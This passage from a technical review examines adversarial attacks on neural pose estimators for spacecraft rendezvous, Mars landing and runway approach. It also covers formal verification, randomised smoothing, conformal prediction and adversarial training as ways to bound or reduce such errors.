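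Khadka and colleagues presented their attacks on spacecraft pose estimation at the IEEE Aerospace Conference in March 2022. They noted that most earlier research had attacked classifiers and only a few studies had looked at networks that output continuous values, such as a pose. Their optimisation-based attack worked better than the other two they tried, iterated FGSM and AdvGAN.

This ranking is plausible because AdvGAN gives up some strength for speed and iterated FGSM takes fairly crude steps. However, such a ranking also depends on the settings, and a fair comparison has to hold either the size of the change to the image or the pose error constant.

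The later study, by Wang and colleagues at City, University of London and ESA, used one-step FGSM. They wrote that they knew of no earlier literature on adversarial attacks in spacecraft relative pose estimation. The claim is still in the journal version, which appeared online in November 2024, more than two years after Khadka and colleagues presented their work. But Wang and colleagues went beyond errors in single images and used the attacked estimates to steer a simulated chaser.

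### The simulated approach to Jason-1

For the simulation, Wang and colleagues used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to render 13 approaches to a model of the Jason-1 satellite. Each approach ran from 60 m to 10 m and produced 2,500 colour images of 744 × 480 pixels. The target was fixed in five approaches and rotated by up to 10° either way in the other eight, so the images covered a much narrower range of attitudes than a tumbling satellite would show.

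The network is based on Darknet-19, a convolutional network from 2017, and uses direct regression to estimate pose. It reduces each image to 1,000 numbers. One output layer uses these to calculate the three position coordinates, and another uses them to calculate six numbers that encode attitude. The six-number encoding avoids a problem with quaternions. Two quaternions with opposite signs represent the same attitude, so the correct output can jump after a small change in attitude.

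Wang and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the 32,500 images and tested it on the rest. Its average errors were about 0.49 m and 0.68°. It may make larger errors on unfamiliar images, because consecutive frames are only about 2 cm apart. If the team split the images at random, almost every test image had a near-copy in the training set.

The training images included random blur, noise, compression and brightness changes, so the network was already trained on some ordinary corruption. Wang and colleagues then attacked every test image with FGSM, using full knowledge of the network and perturbation sizes (ε) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The errors grew with ε, though Wang and colleagues describe the attitude error as stable from 0.01 to 0.1, with a dramatic increase above 0.3. They show the average errors in a bar chart but do not state what share of images exceeded a pose tolerance.

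### Were the changes invisible?

Wang and colleagues do not state a pixel scale for ε, but they describe 0 as no change and 1 as a heavily distorted image, which makes sense only if brightness runs from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, a change of 1 would be a single brightness step, which almost nobody would notice. The smallest budget in the same project's Mars-landing experiment is 1/255, which also suggests a 0-to-1 scale. On that scale, a budget of 0.01 is about 3 of the 255 brightness steps, 0.05 is about 13, and 0.3 is about 77.

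City St George's, the researchers' university, described the changes as "visibly imperceptible" in its press release, *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*. That is probably fair at a budget of 0.01. At 0.05, a viewer might notice faint grain against black space, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget. At 0.3, the pattern would be obvious. The steep rise in attitude error therefore came only with changes that anyone looking at the image could see.

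Nobody looks at every frame an autonomous chaser captures, so a visible attack could still work. However, an attacker needs more control over the image to make larger changes, and simple software checks are more likely to catch them.

The published attack formula adds or subtracts ε without clipping the result to the valid range, which is a problem at the largest budgets. A black pixel darkened by 0.3 would have a brightness of −0.3, which no ordinary image file can store. If the team's software did clip the images, many pixels changed by less than ε.

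Wang and colleagues also report no comparison with random patterns of the same size. At ε = 0.01, a random pattern would probably do little, for the reasons given earlier. At ε = 0.5, it might ruin the estimate by itself, so it is unclear how much of the error at that budget came from crafting the pattern.

### Missed approaches

In the closed-loop test, the chaser started 60 m from the target and had to stop 10 m away, to within 1 m. At each step, the network estimated the pose from a rendered image, and simple guidance software moved the camera by up to 1 m towards the stopping point. Blender then rendered the next image from the new position.

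Wang and colleagues used FGSM to alter 5, 10, 15 or 20 consecutive frames, starting when the chaser was 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 m from the target. They report one outcome for each of the 24 combinations at each budget. The table counts the approaches in which the chaser missed its stopping point. Each column for attack length covers six starting distances.

| ε | Brightness steps | 5 frames | 10 frames | 15 frames | 20 frames | Missed, out of 24 |
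|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 77 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In ESA's summary, the chaser usually fails to reach its position if the attack lasts more than 15 frames inside 30 m. This is true overall, but the outcome depends strongly on the budget. Among attacks of 15 or 20 frames that began at 30 m or closer, all 18 with budgets of 0.05, 0.3 or 0.5 succeeded, but only one of six succeeded at 0.1 and none at 0.01.

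Some attacks that began at close range left no clean images to correct the error, so their results do not necessarily show that the network was easier to mislead there. At 1 m per frame, a chaser 20 m from the target reaches its stopping point in ten frames, so an attack of ten frames or more that begins there continues until the chaser should have arrived. The same is true of every attack that began at 10 m and of the 20-frame attacks that began at 30 m. Attacks that left no clean images caused a miss in 23 of 40 cases, compared with 15 of 80 for attacks that ended earlier.

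The simulated motion was also unrealistic. According to the published formula, the guidance software calculates the camera's new position by subtracting up to 1 m from the estimated position, not the true one. If the chaser is 30 m away but the network estimates 33 m, the formula places the camera at 32 m. The chaser then instantly jumps back by 2 m, which no thruster could make it do.

A real chaser would continue from its true position at roughly its previous speed, and its navigation filter might reject an estimate that suddenly changed by 3 m. The simulation had no such filter, so it may exaggerate the effect of a short attack. But it also left out momentum, and a real chaser that had overestimated the range could be moving too fast to stop when the error became clear. Wang and colleagues do not report how far off each chaser was, or whether it came too close or stayed too far away, so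 the misses cannot be counted as collisions.

The attack also used the true pose for every frame, which the simulator supplied but a real attacker might not have. FGSM needs a reference pose to calculate the loss. An attacker on board could avoid this need with a targeted attack.

### What a one-step attack can miss

For any valid altered image within the budget,

pose error under FGSM ≤ largest pose error possible within the budget.

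This holds because FGSM tries only one of the many images the budget allows. A one-step attack can therefore prove that a network is vulnerable, but it gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable. The exception is an attack that produces invalid images, such as the unclipped ones described above, because an attacker could not use them.

The results at 0.05 and 0.1 suggest that FGSM failed to find stronger attacks. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 may also change it by only 0.05, so every attack that worked at 0.05 was also available at 0.1. Ten attacks worked at 0.05, but FGSM caused only two misses at 0.1, both for combinations that had also caused misses at 0.05. If the runs are repeatable, FGSM failed to find at least eight successful attacks at 0.1.

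This can happen because FGSM always moves each pixel by the full budget. If the pose error rises along the chosen direction up to a change of 0.05 and then falls, a step of 0.1 overshoots the peak. But each combination has only one outcome, so some of the difference could come from random variation between runs.

The choice of loss may have hidden vulnerability too. Wang and colleagues trained their network with the loss

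L = e^(−2σₚ)·Lₚ + e^(−2σᵣ)·Lᵣ + 2(σₚ + σᵣ),

where Lₚ is the position error, Lᵣ is the attitude error, and σₚ and σᵣ are weights that the network learns. If the attack used this combined loss, as the attack formula suggests, each pixel moved in whichever direction raised the total. Where the position term had the steeper slope, FGSM would have followed it even if this reduced the attitude error. The stable attitude error at small budgets therefore does not show that attitude was hard to attack. An attack on attitude alone could settle that.

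Such a loss also increases each estimate's existing error, whatever its direction, so the errors in successive frames may have partly cancelled out. Pushing every estimate in the same direction would probably have moved the chaser further.

### Photographs of the mock-up

Wang and colleagues also attacked their laboratory photographs of a Jason-1 mock-up, after retraining the network on synthetic images of it. Even without an attack, the position error was about 1.43 m according to ESA, apparently after conversion to full scale. This exceeds the 1 m tolerance in the simulated approach, so a chaser relying on single estimates of this quality would often have been outside it.

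FGSM strongly affected the position estimates. Wang and colleagues found that attacks with budgets below 0.05 did more damage on the photographs than on the synthetic images. The attitude error usually stayed below 1° at every budget.

The attitude result is a poor measure of robustness, because the mock-up stood still while the camera moved along a straight line. The true attitude barely changed, so a network that gave nearly the same answer for every photograph would have scored well.

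Range was a harder problem, partly because the images were only 480 × 270 pixels. The synthetic camera had a horizontal focal length of 640 pixels, so a feature 1 m long at 30 m spans about 21 pixels. If the range were estimated from that feature alone, a one-pixel error in its measured length would shift the estimate by about 1.4 m.

The changes to these photographs were digital, and ESA published no pose errors from the projector experiment to compare them with.

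### Landing on Mars

The same project attacked a simulated Mars lander in which a neural network controlled the engines directly from camera images. Wang and Aouf (2024), in *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC*, trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards for good results. They simulated the ground using a terrain model covering about 14 km by 7 km of Jezero Crater. The lander's camera pointed straight down and produced colour images of only 24 × 24 pixels.

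One network was in control above 400 m, a second between 400 m and 30 m, and a third below 30 m. According to ESA, all 300 test landings succeeded without an attack. In the main attack test, FGSM began at a random moment and altered every image until touchdown. With a budget of 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, every landing still succeeded. Larger budgets reduced the success rate, and strong attacks made the guidance perform poorly.

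ESA concludes that the lander's network extracts accurate features despite minor adversarial changes. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that one-step FGSM did not prevent a landing at the perturbation budget tested. A stronger attack might have prevented it.

The lander's tiny images may also have helped it resist attack. Each has 24 × 24 × 3 = 1,728 values, while each image in the simulated rendezvous has more than a million. For a linear output, the √d gap between crafted and random changes is about 42-fold for the lander and 1,035-fold for the rendezvous camera. A real lander would probably need sharper images to avoid rocks, and might lose some of this advantage.

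### Errors that build up along a path

Visual odometry, a related technique, estimates how a camera has moved between successive images and adds up these movements to work out its path. Wang and colleagues cite two 2022 attacks on such systems. Chawla and colleagues showed that adversarial changes to the images increased the drift in a camera's estimated trajectory and distorted the trajectory's shape. Nemcovsky and colleagues substantially increased the errors of a visual odometry network by placing physical patches in the scene, which requires no access to the image data.

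Small errors matter more here because adding up the movements does not remove them. Suppose each of 100 movements has an error of 1 cm. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the final position is typically wrong by about 10 cm. If an attacker makes every error point the same way, the final position is wrong by 1 m. Doubling the number of movements doubles the error from the attack but increases the random error by only about 40%.

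If a chaser estimates its full pose from every image, one clean image can correct the error left by earlier ones. A chaser approaching an unfamiliar object may lack this protection if its network estimates only the change in pose between images. A consistent error in those changes could build up unless the navigation filter detected it.

### Roll and contrast on a runway approach

In aviation, *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to adversarial attacks among three significant challenges for systems that detect runways. A more recent study looked for worst-case changes that could occur naturally in flight, instead of altering individual pixels.

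In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested a network that locates the four corners of a runway and passes them to PnP. They rotated each image as if the aircraft had rolled, and in some tests also changed the contrast. Roll doesn't change the aircraft's position, so the correct position estimate stayed the same. They counted a position error of more than 1,000 m as a failure.

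They compared three ways to search for the worst combination on 100 images. One tried random values. Another used Auto-PGD, the gradient attack from AutoAttack, with a version of PnP that lets gradients through. This gradient-based search is a practical counterexample to Zhang and colleagues' claim that PnP makes white-box attacks impossible.

The third method, GeoRobust, needs no gradients. It divides the range of roll angles into intervals and measures the position error E at the centre of each. If the error cannot change by more than K metres per degree, the largest possible error in an interval is

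E + K·h,

where h is half the interval's width in degrees. Nobody knows K in advance, so GeoRobust keeps every interval that could contain the worst error for some value of K, then divides those intervals again. With roll and contrast together, it divides rectangles in the same way.

GeoRobust found the most failures for every range of roll angles. With roll of up to 10° either way and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, it pushed the median error past 1,000 m within two seconds per image. Auto-PGD levelled off at about 500 m and did worse than random search. With roll of up to 30° and much larger changes in contrast, the estimator could be made to fail on almost every image.

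Gradients may still be useful against individual pixels, despite the poor result for Auto-PGD. They help most when an attacker has to choose the direction of hundreds of thousands of changes at once. For roll alone, a gradient gives only the direction to turn from the current angle, and the error may rise and fall many times over the range. Random search does well in such a small space because a hundred random angles between −15° and 15° are on average only 0.3° apart.

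Theau and Ducoffe recorded an error of 5,000 m when the network failed to detect the runway or found fewer than four corners. Their failure rates therefore combine lost measurements, which flight software can recognise, with plausible but wrong positions, which it may accept. The system was imprecise even on unaltered images, with a median error of about 201 m using the ordinary PnP solver.

Closer than about 2,600 m, a roll of around 15° made 90% of the images fail, while farther out it took about 30°. One possible reason is that a nearby runway fills more of the frame, so rotating the image can push the runway's corners out of view. The software also filled the empty edges of rotated images with mirrored scenery, which a real camera would not record.

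Auto-PGD reached the 45° limit at most distances without finding the failures that GeoRobust found at smaller angles, so an unsuccessful search does not guarantee safety. Theau and Ducoffe therefore overstate the result when they describe cases in which no attack succeeded up to 45° as a zone of guaranteed robustness.

### Which results can be compared

Comparisons are most reliable within a single study, where the network, the images and the definition of failure stay the same. The three search methods tested on the runway images can be compared in this way. The ranking by Khadka and colleagues can guide the choice of attack, but it might change with another network or budget. Results at different budgets in the simulated rendezvous can also be compared, although small differences are unreliable because each combination was run only once.

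The Mars lander survived its smallest budget, but this does not show that it is more robust than the rendezvous network. The chaser also reached its stopping point in every test at its own smallest budget, which was about two and a half times as large. The two systems had different tasks and very different image sizes, and neither faced a strong attack.

Failure rates are also hard to compare across studies because each study defines failure differently. The simulated chaser failed if it missed a point 10 m from the target by more than 1 m, or 10% of the distance. The runway system failed only if its error exceeded 1,000 m. Its median error of 201 m on unaltered images was 5.9% of the distance, which suggests a typical distance of about 3.4 km and a tolerance of nearly 30% of that distance. A lower failure rate for the runway system would therefore not show that it was safer. In their attack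 on household objects, Zhang and colleagues used a criterion based on the object's diameter.

These results also cannot show which current spacecraft networks resist attack best. Church and Nikolian's best configuration locates keypoints with a vision transformer of 840 million parameters, a very different design from the convolutional network that Wang and colleagues attacked. Neither its greater accuracy on ordinary photographs nor the older network's failures show how well it would resist crafted changes. To compare the two, a tester would have to run the same strong attacks on both, using the same images, budget and pose tolerance.

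## Proving that no small change can cause a large pose error

A proof covers every image in a stated set, including those nobody has tried, whereas a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. Researchers have applied this kind of proof, called formal verification, to networks that locate keypoints on runways and parked aircraft. The proofs so far cover fairly small networks and narrow sets of images.

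The property to prove is local robustness. Let x₀ be an image and X a set of altered versions of it. A pose estimator is locally robust at x₀ if

E_T(x) ≤ τ_T and E_R(x) ≤ τ_R for every x in X,

where E_T and E_R are the position and attitude errors and τ_T and τ_R are the tolerances. X is often the set of all images within an L∞ budget ε of x₀, although it can also be a range of brightness levels or some other family of changes.

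Each proof is local, meaning that it applies to one original image. If the target turns by a degree, the next frame needs its own proof. Researchers therefore try to prove the property for a sample of images and report how often they succeed.

### Bounding the output of a two-neuron network

Suppose that a small network estimates range from two pixels, and that an attacker can change them by δ₁ and δ₂, each between −0.01 and 0.01. The network has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged:

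h₁ = max(0, 20δ₁ + 20δ₂ + 0.1),
h₂ = max(0, 20δ₁ + 10δ₂ + 0.1),
Ẑ = 10 + h₁ − h₂.

On the original image, both units output 0.1 and the estimate is 10 m, which is correct. The tolerance is 0.3 m.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values, then carries these through the network.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the first unit | −0.3 | 0.5 |
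| h₁ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Input to the second unit | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Estimated range, Ẑ | 9.6 m | 10.5 m |

The estimate cannot fall outside these bounds. However, they are wider than the tolerance, so they do not prove that the network is robust.

The bounds are also much wider than they need to be. The estimate could reach 10.5 m only if h₁ were 0.5 and h₂ were 0 in the same image. But h₁ reaches 0.5 only when both pixels brighten by 0.01, and then h₂ is 0.4 and the estimate is 10.1 m. The bounds are too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, even though both depend on the same pixels. In a deep network, this extra width can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

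An exact answer is possible because the network is linear once we know which units are on. Two units give four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Estimate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 10 + 10δ₂ | 9.9 to 10.1 m |
| On | Off | 10 + h₁ | 10.0 to 10.1 m |
| Off | On | 10 − h₂ | 9.9 to 10.0 m |
| Off | Off | 10 | 10.0 m |

The error never exceeds 0.1 m, so the network is robust after all.

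### Complete and incomplete methods

A verification method is sound if it certifies only robust networks. It is complete if it also certifies every robust network, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, since it could not certify the robust network above. Checking all four cases is sound and complete, but each extra unit that can switch on or off doubles the number of cases, so twenty such units give about a million.

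Practical complete verifiers use branch and bound to avoid most of this work. They first calculate bounds that take little compute, then split the problem into "on" and "off" cases only where those bounds are inconclusive. A unit that stays on or stays off for every image in the set needs no split. If the network is not robust, a complete verifier will eventually find an image that makes the network fail. In practice, it may run out of time before showing whether the network is robust.

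### Boeing's runway network

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante et al., 2023) applies a complete verifier called Venus to a prototype landing system from Boeing. The system's network locates 16 keypoints on the runway and its markings, and PnP computes a pose from them. The network is a U-Net, which shrinks an image and then expands it again, with shortcuts between the two halves. It has 75 layers, about 2 million parameters and about 1.6 million non-linear units, and it takes a greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels as input.

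Venus originally supported only simpler networks, so Kouvaros and colleagues rebuilt much of it to handle the shortcuts. They also made it compute fast, loose bounds first. These bounds are enough to identify many of the units that never switch, so fewer units need the slower, more precise bounds.

The tests used 20 images and a time limit of three hours. Average running times were not reported. The table shows some of the results. The first two kinds of change affect all pixels together, while the third lets each pixel change independently.

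| Change | Largest change | Proved robust | Failure found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Each pixel independently | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Each pixel independently | 10⁻³ | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as these values suggest, 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 steps. That is a useful range, and Venus proved 16 of the 20 images robust to it. When pixels could change independently, Venus could not prove any image robust even to a budget of 10⁻³, which is about a quarter of one step.

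The proofs at 10⁻⁸ have almost no practical value. The camera frame is 4000 × 3096 pixels, so each input pixel replaces about 990 original ones. Even if the software averages them, changing one original pixel by a single brightness level moves the input pixel by about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is 400 times the allowed change. The proofs therefore cover hardly any real image except the original.

The network was more robust when the changes were limited to small areas around the keypoints. With a budget of 0.01, it was robust on every image when the areas had a size of 2, and on none when they had a size of 64.

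Kouvaros and colleagues also use "robust" in an unusual sense, requiring every keypoint to stay on exactly the same pixel as in the network's output for the original image. This condition does not involve the pose tolerance or the true keypoint locations, so a network could pass with a consistently wrong answer or fail because one keypoint moved by one pixel. A one-pixel move may well matter, because one input pixel is about 36 pixels wide in the original frame, but the study does not report the resulting pose errors.

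### Carrying the pose tolerance back to the keypoints

*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024), from Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, includes the pose tolerance in the calculation. It uses images of a parked airliner with 23 keypoints. The standard tolerance is 10° about each axis, 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third.

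PnP is not linear, but for small keypoint shifts it behaves almost as if it were. If v is the list of 46 shifts, two for each keypoint, the pose changes by approximately M·v, where M is a table of sensitivities with six rows. Suppose that coordinate j may shift by up to dⱼ in either direction. The largest change in pose component i is then

|Mᵢ₁|d₁ + |Mᵢ₂|d₂ + … + |Mᵢ,₄₆|d₄₆,

and this must not exceed the tolerance for that component. Luo and colleagues chose limits dⱼ as large as this condition allows, so keypoints with little influence on the pose received more freedom.

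They then divided each heatmap into patches, with one patch centred on the true keypoint. If the keypoint is allowed to shift by d pixels, the patch is 2d + 1 pixels wide. Each patch counts as a category, and the verifier has to prove that the correct patch keeps the highest average score. This turns a pose problem into a classification problem, which existing verifiers can handle.

The guarantee relies on the linear approximation of PnP, so it is not a complete proof for the pose. Luo and colleagues checked the approximation by setting each keypoint coordinate to a randomly chosen end of its allowed range. At the standard tolerance, about one sample in 1,000 still gave an unacceptable pose. They took 5,000 samples per image, but 46 coordinates have about 70 trillion such combinations, so random sampling could easily miss the worst one. Narrowing the ranges by a factor of 1.5 reduced the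 failures to about seven in a million. However, in tests with objects near the aircraft, it also reduced the share of images they could prove robust from about 55% to 17%.

The method also assumes that each heatmap is symmetrical around a single peak. Luo and colleagues found this roughly true for ordinary images and for images with added objects. An attack that creates a second peak could break the assumption, but they did not test such an attack.

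### Blends of images

Luo and colleagues also changed the set of images to verify. Independent pixel changes are a poor description of weather or a passing vehicle, which affect many pixels in a coordinated way. They therefore took an original image X₀ and several altered versions, X₁ to Xₙ, and verified every possible blend of them:

X = ω₀X₀ + ω₁X₁ + … + ωₙXₙ,

where the weights ω are zero or positive and sum to 1. Mathematicians call this set a convex hull. A brighter and a darker copy of an image, for example, give every brightness level in between.

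They tested two networks. The smaller has about 657,000 parameters and takes colour images of 64 × 64 pixels. The larger, based on a common design called ResNet-18, has about 12 million parameters and takes images of 256 × 256 pixels. In the table, each set with objects or blocks contains blends of the original and four altered images. The shares are based only on images for which the network's pose error was acceptable before any change.

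| Network | Change | Tolerance | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Brightness, up to 2 steps | Standard | 56.0% | 223 s |
| Smaller | People or vehicles beside the aircraft | Standard | 55.3% | 73 s |
| Smaller | People or vehicles overlapping it | Standard | 28.0% | 109 s |
| Smaller | People or vehicles beside the aircraft | 1.5 × standard | 85.5% | 23 s |
| Smaller | People or vehicles overlapping it | 1.5 × standard | 50.4% | 60 s |
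| ResNet-18 | Small random blocks away from the aircraft | 1.5 × standard | 93.5% | 314 s |
| ResNet-18 | Small random blocks over keypoints | 1.5 × standard | 94.0% | 1,572 s |

The ResNet-18 proofs are for a network six times the size of Boeing's runway network, but they cover a very different set of images. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, and a pixel-level attacker can change each one independently, whereas a blend of five images can vary in only four directions. A pattern computed by PGD would almost certainly lie outside the set of blends, so these proofs offer no protection against it.

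Blends can also leave out ordinary changes. If one altered image shows a vehicle on the left and another shows one on the right, the set of blends includes both vehicles at half strength, but it excludes both at full strength and a vehicle parked a little further along.

Camera motion is a particular problem for spacecraft. Blending two views of a target gives two faint copies of each edge, whereas the view from halfway between would show one sharp edge in a new place. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their sets do not capture changes of viewpoint, and that earlier methods for camera motion cover only a very limited range.

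### Checking all the keypoints together

Separate limits on each keypoint can also reject a safe network. For the 1 m feature at 10 m in the earlier examples, a range tolerance of 0.3 m allows the measured length to be wrong by about 8.7 pixels. Separate limits would let each end move by only half of that, about 4.4 pixels, in case the two move in opposite directions.

Suppose that the worst image in the set moves both ends 6 pixels to the right. The length does not change, so the range estimate is still correct, and the sideways error is only 2 cm. But both ends exceed their separate limits, so the verifier cannot certify the network. The network would pass a joint limit on the difference between the two shifts.

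In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) developed a method that uses such joint limits. They illustrate the problem with two keypoints in a 3 × 3 image, where the sum of the keypoints' vertical and horizontal errors must lie between −1 and 1. Of the 81 possible combinations of keypoint positions, 30 meet this condition, but separate limits allow only three of those 30.

Their verifier first calculates a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce. The set has the form

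C + α₁G₁ + α₂G₂ + … + αₘGₘ,

where C is a central set of heatmaps, each G is a pattern of changes to it and each α lies between −1 and 1. The same α values apply to all the pixels, so the set keeps track of many of the shared causes that plain interval arithmetic ignores. A solver then looks for heatmaps in this set with peaks that break the joint limit. If none exist, the keypoints are provably within their limits.

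If the solver finds a heatmap in the set that gives a large pose error, the result is unknown, because the network may be unable to produce that heatmap. The method is therefore sound but incomplete.

The search would normally need about 94,200 yes-or-no variables, one for each pixel of each heatmap. Luo and Liu removed pixels that could never be the peak, which left about 53 on average when objects appeared beside the aircraft and about 820 when they overlapped it.

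Luo and Liu tested their method on the smaller network from the earlier study. The table gives results for blends with four images of objects beside the aircraft. For comparison, they also tested 100 random blends per image and counted how often all 100 passed.

| Attitude tolerance | Position tolerance | Passed random tests | Proved, joint limits | Proved, separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
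| 10° | 4, 4 and 20 m | 100% | 97.0% | 53.0% |
| 5° | 2, 2 and 10 m | 100% | 98.0% | 0% |
| 2° | 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 99.5% | 62.1% | 0% |
| 1° | 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 90.7% | 7.2% | 0% |

Joint limits work better than separate limits but are slower, averaging 36 seconds per image at the standard tolerance compared with 22 seconds. Proofs were harder when objects overlapped the aircraft, with 51.6% of images proved in an average of 231 seconds.

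The last row matters most for spacecraft, which may need a tolerance of 1° or tighter near a target. Only 97 of the 200 images met that tolerance before any change, and Luo and Liu could prove only seven of those robust. Most of the other 90 passed the random tests, so they are neither proved robust nor known to fail. Random tests are more informative here than in pixel space because the blends vary in so few directions.

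The joint limits come from the same linear approximation of PnP as before, so the proof is rigorous for the keypoints but only approximate for the pose.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and combines the answers. For a continuous output such as range, it can take the median. This method does not require analysing the network's internal units.

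The guarantee comes from the noise. If an attacker changes the image by a distance ε, measured by the L2 norm, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by ε. When the noise has standard deviation σ, this move cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than a known amount. As a result, the median for the altered image must lie between two percentiles of the estimates for the original image:

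Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ is the same bell-curve probability as in the noise tests.

With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, these are the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles. Suppose they are 9.8 m and 10.2 m for a target at 10 m. No change of length 0.2 or less can then push the median estimate outside that range, so its error stays within a tolerance of 0.3 m. The argument holds for a network of any size or design.

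Running the network so many times is slow. About 200 noisy copies are enough to be 99% confident that the highest estimate lies above the 97.7th percentile, and the same number gives 99% confidence that the lowest lies below the 2.3rd. FastPose-ViT takes 75 ms per frame on its small processor, so 200 runs would take 15 seconds. The guarantee applies only to the median estimate, so the chaser would also have to run the network on many noisy copies in flight. The network must still be accurate under noise of about 26 brightness steps.

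Smoothing is also harder to use on large images. In a greyscale crop of 448 × 448 pixels, an attacker limited to a change of length 0.2 can alter about 2,600 pixels by one brightness step each. Altering every pixel by one step is a change of length 1.76. To cover that change with the same two percentiles, σ would have to be 0.88, and noise that strong would hide the target. Smoothing is therefore much more useful against changes with a small total length than against a faint pattern over the whole image.

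### Conformal prediction for runway detection

Conformal prediction also gives a guarantee without analysing the network, but the guarantee covers ordinary images rather than the worst case. It uses the network's past errors to set the margin added to a new prediction.

Suppose engineers measure a detector's error on 99 calibration images and sort the errors by size. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. Adding a margin of that size on either side of the detector's prediction gives a range that contains the true value at least 90% of the time, however the network works.

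*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the first step of a landing system, in which a detector draws a box around the runway. Later steps locate the runway's corners, so the box must contain the whole runway. Ordinary detectors often cut off a small part. One had an average precision of 96.88% by the usual standard, but only 0.77% when a correct box had to contain the entire runway.

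They aimed for 70% of boxes to contain the whole runway. A box can be wrong on any of its four sides, so they divided the remaining 30% equally and allowed each side to be wrong 7.5% of the time. They tested two detectors and two ways of enlarging the boxes. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. Average precision by the stricter standard rose to between 52.7% and 56.9%.

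The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new image and the calibration images are equally likely to have come in any order. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing an altered image because it causes a large error. That error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and it may be the largest every time. A detector with a 99% conformal guarantee could then fail on every attacked frame.

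A change in conditions can break the assumption even without an attacker. Zouzou and colleagues point out that the calibration images must match those the system processes in use, which is difficult for a spacecraft calibrated on synthetic images. Even when they match, the guarantee holds only on average over images. Consecutive frames look similar, so failures may come in long runs.

Zouzou and colleagues also mention versions of the method that remain valid under attack. One uses networks with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change as the input changes, so the method can allow for the attacker's effect in advance. Zouzou and colleagues did not include attacks in their own runway tests.

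### Verifiers and the size of pose networks

The largest network in these pose studies has 12 million parameters, while Church and Nikolian's vision transformer has 840 million. Vision transformers also multiply internal values together and use softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. Luo and colleagues replaced softmax in their much simpler network because the function made verification harder.

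A network intended for flight may be far smaller, because spacecraft processors are limited. But the difficulty of a proof also depends on how the images can vary and on the error tolerance. Venus could not prove anything useful about independent pixel changes on a network with 2 million parameters. The ResNet-18 proofs succeeded because the images varied in only four directions and the tolerance was 15°. Most proofs failed on a network with 657,000 parameters and a tolerance of 1°, even for simple blends.

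Image size matters too. Some spacecraft networks take 448 × 448 pixel crops, which have 16 times as many pixels as the input to Boeing's runway network. The simulated Mars lander uses images of only 24 × 24 pixels, so it may be a more realistic candidate for pixel-level proofs than any of the rendezvous networks.

None of the three keypoint studies verified the software that finds the target and crops the image. A proof for a fixed crop no longer applies if the attack moves the bounding box, so engineers would have to verify the detector as well, or prove the result for every crop it might produce. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest combining verification with lighter checks that run during operation if large networks remain too difficult to verify.

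## Defences and how they should be tested

Most pose networks are still too large to verify, so engineers rely on defences whose strength they can measure only by attacking them. A defence can change the network's weights, check each image or pose estimate as it arrives, add a second sensor, or alter the target's surface. Each has drawbacks, and an attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack to evade it.

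### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where θ is the network's weights and y the correct output. For each batch of training images, an attack such as PGD first searches for the δ that raises the loss most. Software then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In pose estimation, y is the true pose and stays the same throughout.

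Seven steps of PGD need seven extra gradient calculations for every ordinary one, so training takes roughly eight times as long. The network may also become less accurate on unaltered images. If a linear range estimator has an error of e on the clean image, its largest error within an L∞ budget is

|e| + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The absolute values of the four-pixel estimator's weights add up to 40, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.01 can push a perfect estimate off by 0.40 m. Under the same attack, an estimator with a clean error of 0.10 m and weights that add up to 15 in absolute value is never wrong by more than 0.25 m. Adversarial training would favour the second estimator, although it is less accurate without an attack.

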